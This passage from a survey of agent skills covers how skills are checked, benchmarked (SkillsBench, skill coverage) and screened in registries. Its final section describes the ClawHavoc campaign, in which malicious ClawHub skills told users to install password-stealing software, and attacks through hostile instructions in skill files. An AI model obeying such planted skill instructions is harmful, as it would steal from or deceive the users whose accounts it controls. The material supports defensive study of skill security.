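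If the output fails a test, the verifier explains the likely cause and suggests a change. The first session revises the skill and runs it again, while the tests stay the same. Once the skill passes them all, the system runs it in a fresh environment against the benchmark's own hidden tests. Both sessions receive only the pass or fail result. A failure means the verifier's tests were too weak, so the verifier writes stricter ones and the cycle continues. The system allows at most 5 rounds of hidden tests and 15 repairs.

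Agents using the resulting skills passed 71.1% of tasks on SkillsBench, a benchmark of professional work, 40.5 percentage points more than without skills. Skills written by one model also raised the scores of six other models by about 35 to 44 points. *Dynamic Agent Skills* reports that the pass rate fell to 41.1% without the verifier. The verifier therefore seems to account for about 30 of the 40.5 points, although, like Voyager's judge, it guides repairs as well as rejecting bad skills.

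The method's reliance on hidden tests seriously limits its use outside a benchmark. The system uses them to detect when the verifier's own tests are too weak and, if no version of a skill passes completely, to choose which version to keep. The 71.1% was therefore measured on tasks whose hidden tests had helped choose the skill. A user who wants concert tickets has no hidden tests, so the system would stop at the first skill that passed the verifier's own tests.

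### Contracts that change when they are wrong

A system can also check its skills against what happens later. Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, give each skill a contract that states when it applies and what an observer should see if an agent follows it. After an attempt, software scores the behaviour against all the contracts that apply:

q = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all applicable criteria

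The attempt passes if q is at least 0.7 and it violates no criterion marked as essential.

Suppose a ticket contract gives a weight of 2 to collecting a confirmation number, 1 to asking about the grand tier first, and 1 to finishing within ten questions. A call that meets the first two criteria scores 3/4 = 0.75 and passes. If the tickets are for the wrong night, the contract was too lenient. A call that starts with the orchestra and gets the right tickets after twelve questions scores only 0.5 and fails, so the contract was too strict. In either case, a language model proposes a revision because the contract's result doesn't match the actual outcome.

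Skill-V tests the revised contract on stored earlier attempts. The revised contract must not contradict the real outcomes more often than the old one, reject a larger share of the successes, or have a lower balanced accuracy. The next table applies these rules to an invented set of 12 successes and 8 failures.

| Measure | Current contract | Proposed revision |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
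| Failures accepted | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreements with outcomes | 6 of 20 (30%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Successes rejected | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 71% |

The revision meets all three requirements, even though it accepts one more failure than the current contract. This may be a good tradeoff if the goal is to improve an agent's average. It is less attractive to someone whose money is at stake, because accepting a bad purchase usually costs them more than rejecting a good one.

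Ma and colleagues tested variants of the system on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks:

| Variant | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Library that never changes | 73.4% |
| New skills, but no revisions | 68.8% |
| New skills, and revisions only after failures | 67.2% |
| All revisions, but no test on earlier attempts | 75.0% |
| Complete system | 95.3% |

Without the test on earlier attempts, the system made 46 revisions, 9 of which worsened at least one of the three measures. With the test, it made 10 revisions. The jump from 75.0% to 95.3% suggests that preventing bad revisions matters a great deal. The smaller differences are weaker evidence. All five percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 64, so the first two may differ by only three tasks. The agent's model also learns alongside the library, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training.

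Skill-V's test covers revisions but not new skills. When an agent fails a task, a language model writes a new skill, and the agent can use it immediately, before it has a contract to test. The test also can't show whether a change to the instructions will help, because the stored attempts followed the old instructions. It shows only whether the new contract would have judged those attempts more accurately.

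### Zep: skills with citations

*Learning by Doing* describes Zep Agent Skills, a service that turns records of agents' work into skills. The paper comes from Zep, the company that sells the service. Before admitting a skill, the service mainly checks the attempt behind it. It records each attempt's trajectory, which Zep calls a trace.

Zep checks who submitted a verdict to tell self-reported outcomes from independently confirmed ones. It accepts a tool or outside system as independent only after someone has registered it as a verifier, and a person needs permission to verify outcomes. Only independently confirmed successes can support a new skill. A failed attempt and its successful retry count as one piece of support, so an agent can't add evidence for a skill by retrying.

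This establishes who gave a verdict but not whether the verdict was right. A company can also import scores from its agent-monitoring platform. Once someone has set a pass mark and registered the import as a verifier, Zep treats these scores as strong evidence, even though a language model may have assigned them.

Two language-model roles then prepare the skill. The Reflector proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one, and cites events in the traces for each claim. Ordinary code checks that these events exist in the traces. The Curator decides whether the events support each claim and compares the proposal with the current library, so that a weaker rewrite doesn't replace a skill that works. A failed attempt can support a warning, but not a step in the procedure.

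Scanners check for private details copied from a trace, such as names and passwords, and for instructions that came from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted them. Each accepted change creates a new version, and a reviewer can restore an earlier one. If someone deletes a trace, every skill that cites it becomes unavailable until Zep repairs that skill. Skills enter the library automatically by default, though customers can require human approval for every skill or only for those that use certain tools.

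A reviewer sees the evidence for each field of a skill, while the agent gets a copy without the citations. The citations make it much easier to trace a bad step, but a missing step has no citation to examine. A skill based on Hall's ticket call could cite a real event for every step and still put no limit on the service charge.

Zep does not run a new skill before admitting it. That would require a safe test environment and the customer's passwords for each tool, which *Learning by Doing* calls impractical. Customers can run their own tests and make admission depend on the results. If they don't, the only evidence for the skill is that the original attempt succeeded, and the first agent to try the written skill will already be relying on it.

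Later use provides more evidence. Search results depend partly on a weight, which Zep updates whenever an independent verifier confirms how a task with the skill turned out:

w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) ÷ (k + t)

n is the number of separate attempts the skill is based on, counting an attempt and its retries as one. t is the number of confirmed uses, and s is how many of those succeeded. The constant k sets how much the original evidence counts. With k = 4, a skill based on one attempt starts with a weight of 0.5. Six successful uses raise the weight to (2 + 6)/10 = 0.8, and six failures lower it to 0.2.

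Zep also calculates a trust value, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. Ten successes in ten uses give a trust value of about 72%, which is suitably cautious. However, the success rate and the trust value both measure how often agents succeed when they use the skill, and a capable agent might have succeeded without it. If agents complete 90% of a certain kind of task without the skill, a skill that adds nothing will still show a success rate of about 90%. *Learning by Doing* acknowledges that only a controlled comparison can estimate a skill's effect.

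### Gains on tasks already solved

In Zep's experiments, a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, acted as the teacher and attempted every task in three benchmarks, where programs check whether each attempt succeeded. Zep compiled skills from the teacher's successful attempts. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills, at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain in percentage points | Teacher |
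|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (bank customer service) | 97 | 13.1–46.4% | 21.6–52.8% | 5.2–15.5 | 57.2% |
| AppWorld (code that operates apps) | 147 | 68.5–92.7% | 87.3–98.0% | 4.5–18.8 | 97.3% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office operations) | 625 | 27.7–49.9% | 37.9–58.3% | 8.4–11.4 | 52.8% |

The skills helped in all 26 comparisons. Only 4 of the 8 banking results are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be luck.

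Because the cheaper models repeated the teacher's tasks, the gains measure how much skills help with a task that another agent has already solved. The average gain was 17.0 points on banking tasks that the teacher had solved in all four attempts, but 0.6 on those it had never solved. Some of the banking gain may have come from tool names rather than procedures. The skills included names of hidden tools from the bank's knowledge base, and those names ended in numbers that agents couldn't guess.

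AppWorld provides better evidence about new cases because its tasks come in sets of three variants with different values. Tasks whose own trace supported a skill gained between 5.9 and 22.2 points. The other variants in those sets also had a skill available, but their results changed by only −1.4 to +2.1 points, apart from one gain of 9.0. Agents already did well on AppWorld, which left little room for improvement. Even so, a skill's success on one task seems to be weak evidence that it will help on a close variant.

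Generalising can also do harm. In one set, one variant used the rule "liked and downloaded" and another used "liked or downloaded". Zep kept only one of these rules in the skill, and in two comparisons the agents did worse with the skill than without it. In each comparison on EnterpriseOps-Gym, skills moved 73 to 94 tasks from mostly failing to mostly passing, and 14 to 32 tasks from mostly passing to mostly failing.

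A fourth benchmark, ALFWorld, did test new cases. A small model learned from its own attempts at 204 household games and then played 134 games in unfamiliar rooms. Its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% when every prompt contained the same solved example, and from 74.6% to 82.8% when the example matched the type of task. So skills can carry over to new cases, at least when the tasks are as similar as heating one object and heating another. The model did not improve on tasks with two objects, where its success rate went from 41% to 37% when every prompt contained the same example.

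### How strong the case for checking is

*Dynamic Agent Skills* reviews 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, and grades the evidence for seven patterns. An A requires several controlled ablations, or one clean ablation with independent support, while a B requires one controlled study or a strong measurement. The claim that checked skills do better than unchecked ones gets A/B, the highest grade of the seven.

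Without its steps for practising and verifying new skills, SkillWeaver, a system for web agents, did worse on the hardest tasks than an agent with no skill library. EvoSkill, which keeps skills that do well on held-out tasks, gained 7.3 points on one benchmark and 12.1 on another. The survey concludes only that some checking is usually better than none. More checking may not help, and a strict filter can discard skills that are useful only for rare tasks. The studies use different models, tasks and judges, so their results can't be averaged into one effect.

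These studies measure how well agents perform with a whole library. An individual skill can pass a single test largely by luck. Suppose an agent proposes 100 skills, of which 20 work 95% of the time and 80 work 30% of the time. One test would admit about 19 of the good skills and 24 of the bad ones, so fewer than half of the admitted skills would be good. Requiring three independent passes would admit about 17 good skills and 2 bad ones. Repeating the test is an easy improvement when the task is safe to repeat, but testing a skill that buys concert tickets three times would mean paying for three purchases.

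Repeating a check doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. In Voyager, GPT-4 both wrote the programs and judged the results. The verifier in CoEvoSkills isn't given details of how the skill works, but it gets the same instructions as the session that wrote the skill. If the instructions ask for "two tickets for Saturday", both may treat this as the evening performance, and a skill that books the wrong performance will then pass the tests. Evidence from outside the model, such as a reply from the ticket agency, is more independent, but it doesn't show which performance the user meant.

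### When an admitted skill goes out of date

Because websites and company rules change, *Dynamic Agent Skills* recommends checks that a system can run again. The PSN system undoes a change to its library if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. With so few tasks, one unlucky failure could make PSN undo a good change, and a fault that appears in one run out of ten would probably go unnoticed.

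Old skills also interfere with useful ones. When researchers stopped a system called AutoRefine from merging and removing skills, its library grew to 4.5 times the size and its pass rate on travel planning fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. In another study in the survey, agents chose the right skill 92% of the time from a library of 64 skills, but only 64% of the time from a library of 256 skills. An admission check that tests each skill separately can't prevent this, because every skill in an overcrowded library may be good.

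The judge in these systems is usually a language model, a benchmark's test program or a verifier that a company has registered. It normally checks the result of a whole attempt at one task, and Zep also checks the text of the skill. Neither check covers side effects that the judge doesn't look for, or what happens when an agent combines several skills.

These checks are most likely to fail on personal tasks. A ticket agency can confirm that it sold two seats for Saturday, but only the user knows that they wanted the matinee. If the agency is a registered verifier, Zep would count the sale as a confirmed success and could turn it into a skill that buys evening tickets. Requiring the user's verdict would prevent this, but many users wouldn't give one after every errand, so the agent would learn few skills from those users.

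## Measuring what a skill adds and how much of it was tested: SkillsBench and skill coverage

An admission check can show that an agent succeeded with a new skill, but the agent might have succeeded without it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures what skills add by having agents attempt the same tasks with and without them. This comparison doesn't show how much of each skill the agents used. If an agent succeeds by using one instruction out of twenty, its success provides no evidence about the other nineteen.

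### The same task with and without the skill

Each SkillsBench task has written instructions, a container, a reference solution and a test script. The container is an isolated copy of a computer system with the files the agent needs. The script checks the agent's output, and the agent passes only if every check succeeds. No language model judges the output. The reference solution must pass the same script, which shows that the task is possible.

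The two conditions are identical except that in one, the container also includes a folder of expert-written skills. Any difference in results should therefore come from the skills or from chance. The instructions never mention the skills, and the agent has to decide whether to open them.

Contributors proposed 400 tasks, and reviewers accepted 87, most of which would take a specialist one to four hours. Reviewers also rejected skills that contained a task's file names, constants or expected answers, because a skill is supposed to help with a class of tasks.

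Li and colleagues report the difference between the two pass rates and also a normalised gain, which compares this difference with the room for improvement:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) ÷ (1 − pass rate without)

For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro running in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, passed 36.0% of the time without skills and 60.8% with them, a gain of 24.8 percentage points. The agent had failed 64.0% of the time without skills, so g = 24.8/64.0, or about 39%.

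The normalised gain can be misleading on its own. An agent that improves from 90% to 95% has a normalised gain of 50%, and so does one that improves from 10% to 55%, although the second agent improves by nine times as many percentage points.

### What expert-written skills add

The current version of the benchmark covers 18 configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs it. Every configuration attempted every task three times in each condition, for 9,396 attempts in all. The table shows seven configurations and the average of all 18. OpenHands is open-source agent software that works with models from many companies.

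| Software and model | Without skills | With skills | Difference in points | Normalised gain | Attempts that opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% | 92.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 37.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% | 68.2% |
| OpenHands, Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% | 74.3% |
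| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 38.7% | 90.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 28.7% | 54.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% | 46.4% |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 | 25.5% | 72.6% |

All 18 configurations did better with skills, so the average improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the improvement might come from giving the agent more text of any kind. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ruling this out would require a comparison with irrelevant text of the same length.

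The same skills improve scores by different amounts in different software. They added 18.2 points for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands. Opus 4.7 opened skills slightly more often in OpenHands, so how often it opened them doesn't explain the smaller gain there. A user who reads that a skill adds 18 points therefore needs to know which model and software produced that figure.

The effect of adding skills also varied widely between tasks. No agent completed an analysis of hedge funds' regulatory filings without skills, but agents passed 68.5% of the time when given a skill that explained how to find and compare the filings. On 13 of the 87 tasks, the pass rate was lower with skills.

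The largest of these drops was 7.4 points. Each task has 54 attempts per condition (18 configurations, three times each), so the drop amounts to 4 fewer passes, which could easily be chance. A tester would need about 700 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 50% to 42.6%. The benchmark therefore can't be used to identify which skills are slightly harmful.

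Li and colleagues compared individual attempts at these tasks to look for explanations. In some, the skill led the agent to use an unnecessarily heavy method. In others, the agent followed a general recipe instead of a better approach it would otherwise have chosen, or the skill required a tool that the agent couldn't debug. They recommend that skill authors state when a skill does not apply and offer a simpler fallback.

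SkillsBench also found that tasks with the longest skills gained only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for tasks with the shortest. But only five tasks had such long skills, and those tasks may have been hard to improve for other reasons.

### Why agents' own skills did worse

Li and colleagues tested whether agents could write skills as good as the experts', which would remove the need to pay experts. One agent session used Anthropic's official guide to writing skills to write skills for a task, without solving the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with those skills.

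| Configuration | No skills | Self-written skills | Expert-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three configurations scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with self-written skills than with no skills. The first version of *SkillsBench*, from February 2026, reported an average drop of only 1.3 points across five configurations, one of which, with Opus 4.6, gained 1.4 points. In that version, the agent wrote its guidance and then solved the task, apparently in a single session. The models and tasks have also changed, so the larger drop doesn't mean that agents have become worse at writing skills.

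Li and colleagues examined a small number of attempts, chosen because the conditions gave very different results, and found four mechanisms:

- **Agents ignored the skills.** In 10 of 12 attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never opened or mentioned them.
- **Writing used up the attempt.** In Claude Code, both sessions shared one trial. In a task that involved converting a 3D model, the first session produced a correct file in a temporary folder, but the trial ended before the second session produced anything.
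- **Agents trusted confident errors.** A skill for estimating an object's mass from a 3D scan insisted that the coordinates were in millimetres. The second session ran the skill's script without question, and its answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The expert-written skill warned against exactly this assumption.
- **The clearest success was a leaked answer.** For a task about fixing a web page, the first session had access to the page and listed every element that the test script would check.

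Jiang and colleagues, citing the first version, attribute the deficit to skills that contain incorrect or overly specific advice. The scan example fits that explanation, but it also shows that a test script can be at fault. Ten days after these attempts, someone changed the script to also accept answers based on millimetres.

The audit doesn't fully explain the deficit. An agent that never opens a skill should do about as well as one that has none, so unread skills can explain the lack of benefit but not a drop of 11 points. Codex and Gemini CLI also used skills written in advance, so writing skills can't have used up their attempts. Missing data may explain a little of the deficit, since Gemini CLI has results for only 253 of 261 attempts, but counting the other eight as failures lowers its score by at most 3 points. The experiment is good evidence against relying on skills produced this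 way, but weaker evidence that agents can't write useful ones.

### Searching for a skill among 34,000

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that SkillsBench makes skills look more useful than they are in ordinary use. For example, one SkillsBench task is to count flooding days at river stations. The three skills provided for it come close to a full solution, since they explain how to download the water levels, give the web address of the flood thresholds, and include code for counting the days.

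SkillsBench's rules are meant to prevent this, but its audit partly supports the criticism. On the ten tasks where skills helped most, the effective skills supplied details such as the right data source, the exact file format the test script inspects, or a property it checks. The 16.6 points therefore measure the benefit of a very well-matched skill. Li and colleagues also chose skills from the top quarter by quality and describe their setup as optimistic.

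To test more realistic conditions, Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and had three models attempt 84 SkillsBench tasks three times each. They made the expert-written skills progressively harder for the agents to get.

| How the agent gets skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must load all the expert-written skills | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| It can choose which of them to load | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
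| It searches a collection that includes them | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| It searches a collection without them | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| It has no skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

For Claude, the benefit of skills shrinks from 20.0 points in the first row to 3.0 when no expert has written a skill for the task. In that case, the other two models do slightly worse than with no skills. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. This is plausible, but a gap of 2 points is only about 5 attempts out of 252, which is too few to establish it.

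Agents often failed to load useful skills that were available to them. When Claude could choose which skills to load, it loaded all the expert-written ones in only 49% of attempts. When the researchers added irrelevant skills, this fell to 31%, and the pass rate dropped to 43.5%. Searching for skills causes further losses, as Claude's best search method placed only 65.5% of the relevant expert-written skills among its top five results.

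Agents can recover some of the benefit by adapting the skills they find. In one method, an agent attempts the task, judges its own work, and rewrites the skills to suit the task. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the expert-written skills, but made no real difference when it didn't (38.4% before, 37.9% after). Rewriting seems to help agents use relevant knowledge, but not create it. It also requires an extra attempt at every task, which removes much of the efficiency that reusable skills are supposed to bring.

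### A skill that helps one task and hurts another

SkillsBench measures the combined effect of all the skills supplied with a task. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, try to isolate the effect of each skill in a library. They had GPT-5.1 attempt 15 tasks in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, with 12 randomly chosen parts of a library of 103 skills. Each skill had a 40% chance of being in each part. For each skill and task, they calculated

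effect = success rate with the skill − success rate without it

Because the choice is random, other skills should not systematically favour one side of the comparison.

One skill requires the agent to match names in a note to the user's contacts before requesting money. On a task about sharing expenses, its effect was +0.50. If six of the 12 parts included the skill, this could mean 5 successes in 6 with it and 2 in 6 without it. On a task that needed only one app, the effect was −0.67, which could mean 1 success in 6 with the skill and 5 in 6 without it. The skill is useful when names are ambiguous but otherwise makes the agent check contacts for no reason. Its average effect over the 15 tasks was −0.03, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that the skill made no difference.

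Wang and colleagues report that the effects of over 90% of the skills varied by more than 0.40 between tasks, and conclude that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. The variation is weak evidence for this conclusion because noise alone could produce it. With only 12 attempts per task, each estimate of a skill's effect has a standard deviation of up to 0.29. At that level of noise, 15 estimates for a skill with no effect would typically spread over a range of about 1.0. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran too few attempts to test the individual estimates.

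Using the estimates to choose skills for new tasks provides better evidence. For each new task, the system finds the eight test tasks with the most similar descriptions, uses them to predict each skill's effect, and leaves out skills that seem likely to hurt performance. GPT-5.1 completed 52.5% of AppWorld's 417 harder tasks without skills, 49.9% with a skill library from an earlier method, and 66.4% with the complete system.

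That system also reorganises the library and adds five hand-written rules. On an easier set of tasks, choosing which skills to leave out for each task accounted for 7.5 of the 15.5 points gained. When the researchers instead left out the skills that seemed most helpful, performance fell by 4.7 points, so the estimates must contain some real information, even if many of them are wrong.

Two of the seven models did no better with the method on a customer-service benchmark. Producing the estimates also takes 180 attempts, which Wang and colleagues repeat for every model because models respond differently to the same skill.

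### Turning instructions into constraints

Even a careful comparison of pass rates doesn't show which instructions the agent used. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, June 2026) breaks a skill into constraints of the form "When (condition), the agent shall (behaviour)", adapted from a format that engineers use to write requirements.

One skill for working with spreadsheets contains the instruction "Always use Excel formulas instead of calculating values in Python and hardcoding them." The corresponding constraint applies whenever the agent puts a calculated value into a spreadsheet, and it requires an Excel formula for that value. Each attempt gets one of three labels for this constraint:

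| What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|
| It copies names from a PDF into a spreadsheet and calculates nothing | Not covered |
| It enters =SUM(B2:B13) in the cell for the total | Pass |
| It adds the figures in Python and enters the result, 4300 | Fail |

In the first attempt, the condition never arises, so there is no evidence about the instruction. A fail counts as covered because the situation arose and the agent's response was visible. The coverage of a set of attempts is

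coverage = (number of passes + number of fails) ÷ number of labels

For these three attempts, it is 2/3, or 67%. Loading the skill or discussing the instruction doesn't count.

The third attempt shows what the labels add to an ordinary test. If 4300 is the right total, a test script that reads only the number will pass the attempt. But the total won't update when the user changes one of the figures. The instruction exists to prevent this, and the fail label records that the agent didn't follow it.

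A language model reads the whole skill and proposes candidate constraints. People then remove background information, merge duplicates, and split instructions that contain several requirements. Tan and colleagues obtained 4,283 constraints from the 202 skills in SkillsBench, about 21 per skill.

Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, labels the attempts. To check its reliability, two people independently labelled a sample of 359 cases. They agreed with each other on coverage in 98.05% of cases and on all three labels in 95.54%. The model agreed with the human labels on coverage in 88.58% of cases and on all three labels in 81.89%.

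The high agreement among people suggests that the definitions are clear and most of the remaining disagreements are the model's mistakes. The model got coverage wrong in 41 of the 359 cases. If all 41 errors were in the same direction, the measured coverage would be off by 11 percentage points, but errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The sample came only from attempts by GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the model's coverage judgments may be more or less accurate for other agents.

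### Less than half of the instructions

Tan and colleagues applied the method to five SkillsBench configurations. They then used the fail labels to try to repair failed attempts.

| Configuration | Tasks passed | Constraints covered | Failed tasks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 53.26% | 43.60% | 30.7% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 52.87% | 38.66% | 18.1% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.23% | 45.51% | 15.8% |
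| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 37.55% | 41.64% | 8.6% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.95% | 43.73% | 7.0% |

Average coverage was between 38.66% and 45.51%, so even a benchmark designed for skills leaves more than half of their instructions untested in a typical round of attempts. Some of these gaps are harmless. A PDF skill may explain how to extract text, fill in forms and merge files, but a task that only requires text extraction doesn't need the other instructions. The pass rate on that task is evidence only about text extraction, so it doesn't show someone who wants to fill in forms whether the skill will help.

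Configurations that passed more tasks did not generally cover more constraints. Within each configuration, though, successful attempts covered about 10 percentage points more than unsuccessful ones. Tan and colleagues report coverage of 50% to 61% for successful attempts and 42% to 48% for unsuccessful ones. Claude Code's overall coverage of 38.66% is below both ranges. An overall average can't be lower than the averages of both groups if all three are calculated the same way, so the figures probably weight the attempts differently.

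When a constraint applied, agents obeyed it 73.3% of the time in successful attempts and 69.5% in unsuccessful ones, a small difference. Evidently, agents often succeed while ignoring some of a skill's instructions and fail while following most of them. A high share of pass labels is therefore weak evidence that the agent did what its user wanted.

To repair the skills, Tan and colleagues checked each failed task for constraints that the agent had violated. Another language model judged whether the violation could have contributed to the failure. If so, they rewrote the skill to emphasise the neglected instruction, for example as a checklist item or a mandatory step, without adding new knowledge about the task. In one case, an agent tried to read a PDF's metadata without first loading the function that the skill specified, so the new version made loading it an explicit first step.

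The agents then attempted the failed tasks three more times and passed 16.0% of them on average. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that agents sometimes fail because they don't use knowledge the skill already contains. However, they report no comparison with repeats using the original skills. An agent that passes a task 30% of the time will fail it on most first attempts, then pass 30% of its repeats without any change to the skill. Running three repeats makes the 16.0% more precise but doesn't remove this problem, so the true effect of emphasising the instructions could be much smaller.

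The labels may still be useful to the people who maintain a skill because, unlike a pass rate, they show which constraints were uncovered or failed. Maintainers could add tests for the uncovered constraints, and they might need to clarify the instructions behind the failed ones.

### Following a faulty skill faithfully

SkillsBench uses a test script to check whether the agent's output is correct at the end of each attempt. Skill coverage uses a language model to compare the agent's behaviour with the text of the skill, one instruction at a time. Using both would reveal when an agent produces the correct output without following its instructions, or follows them and still produces an incorrect output.

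Coverage alone can't detect a wrong instruction. For example, the self-written skill for 3D scans would produce a constraint that the agent shall treat coordinates as millimetres when reading them. If the coordinates were in another unit, an agent that obeyed would get a pass label but a badly wrong mass, while an agent that noticed the mistake and used the right unit would get a fail label. Emphasising the instruction would then make the skill worse.

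Skill coverage also cannot detect what a skill leaves out. If a ticket skill, like Hall's first procedure, never checks the final total, an agent could satisfy every constraint and still pay a huge service charge. Hall's report of uncovered situations can include ones that nobody described, because it comes from the program's rules, while Tan and colleagues work only from the skill's text.

A single attempt is also enough to cover a constraint. If a ticket skill requires the agent to check prices against a limit, one attempt with a $40 quote covers that constraint, even though the agent might still mishandle a price quoted for both seats together. All constraints count equally, so a rule about fonts adds as much to the total as a rule against deleting the user's files.

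The main obstacle to testing a private skill this way is the number of attempts required. On average, skills in SkillsBench raise the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, a tester would need about 135 attempts with the skill and 135 without it. At about $1.70 per attempt, the benchmark's average for GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, the test would cost roughly $460. A company might pay that for a skill that thousands of people use. A person testing a skill for getting concert tickets would also need a simulated agency to take the 270 calls.

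## Screening skills that strangers share

Few people would pay for hundreds of trial runs to test a private skill, so using one that somebody else has written is tempting. In 1995, Hall raised the idea of assistants sharing know-how. Public registries now offer tens of thousands of skills that anyone can download.

Someone who downloads a skill hasn't seen the demonstrations it was learned from or any tests it passed. Its author may have been careless, or may want to steal from whoever installs it. A hostile author also tries to hide the harmful behavior, so ordinary testing reveals less. For example, fifty successful ticket purchases are only weak evidence that a skill won't copy the user's passwords the next time it runs.

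Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that a skill has the same authority as the agent that runs it. A malicious ticket skill could therefore act through any account the agent is logged in to, including accounts unrelated to tickets.

### What registries check

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, and ClawHub is its public registry. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings on 20 March to 65,175 on 22 June. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared it with two other registries in March:

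| Registry | Skills listed | Where the files are | Checks | Skills reported as suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 18,412 | On ClawHub | Antivirus service and a language model | 46.8% |
| Skills.sh | 86,800 | On GitHub | Several outside scanners | 23.0% |
| SkillsDirectory | 36,109 | On GitHub | Moderation and more than 50 rules | 6.0% |

Many skills appear in more than one registry, so the differences in the last column probably reflect the scanners as much as the skills.

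*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the more elaborate process that ClawHub had by the end of May. Three scanners examine each new skill. A language model then combines their results with information about the skill's origin and moderation history, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Koc, Rivera and their colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

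### The ClawHavoc campaign

At the start of the year, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish skills on ClawHub. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that the company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from one campaign, ClawHavoc. The instructions in those 335 skills listed a supposed prerequisite for users to install, which was really software that stole passwords and other data.

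Another group of researchers counted 386 malicious skills published between 27 January and 2 February, according to IT-Administrator's *KI-Assistent OpenClaw wird zur Malware-Falle*. One account published 354 of them, which people downloaded almost 7,000 times. The researchers repeatedly contacted OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, but most of the skills stayed online. Steinberger acknowledged that he could not adequately secure the registry.

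Later counts were higher. *ClawHavoc*, by the security company Antiy, reports at least 1,184 malicious skills. Such totals depend partly on how researchers treat copies. For example, the *Technical Report* (2026) from Snyk, another security company, counts a skill again each time someone republishes it under a new name or author.

ClawHub's operators removed many of the skills, although Antiy found that they had missed some. They also let users report suspicious skills and began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a Google-owned malware service. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub automatically approved skills that VirusTotal judged benign, attached a warning to suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned all active skills every day. The maintainers cautioned that scanning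 was "not a silver bullet" and that cleverly concealed instructions might get through.

### How screening works

Pattern scanning requires the fewest resources of the screening methods. A program searches a skill for danger signs, such as commands that delete files, much as antivirus engines look for known malware. However, useful skills often contain the same patterns as harmful ones. A skill that buys tickets has to send payment details to the ticket agency, which may look like theft. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library for research agents, documents a systematic false alarm in which some scanner rules flagged skills for reading their own access key and contacting the service it belonged to.

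A language model can review what a skill's instructions mean as well as its code. This matters because most of the danger may be in the text. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 84.2% of the vulnerabilities in confirmed malicious skills were in the instruction file and only 8.5% in executable code. But hostile instructions can pass this review too, and agents may then obey them. *Learning by Doing* cites an experiment in which attacks through skill files succeeded up to 80% of the time against leading models.

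Reviewers can also compare the permissions a skill declares with what it does. If a ticket skill declares that it needs only the telephone but also reads saved passwords, a reviewer should reject it. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that controlled a television device and could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, which it did not clearly disclose. ClawHub labelled the skill suspicious, although it was genuine and its author was a known OpenClaw maintainer.

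This comparison requires a declaration, and few skills seem to have one. Xiong and Zhang searched for signs of twelve privileged capabilities, such as running commands or using the network, and found at least one in 85% of the skills they could read. Only 450 of their 153,986 matches came from formal declarations, and the rest came from patterns in the text.

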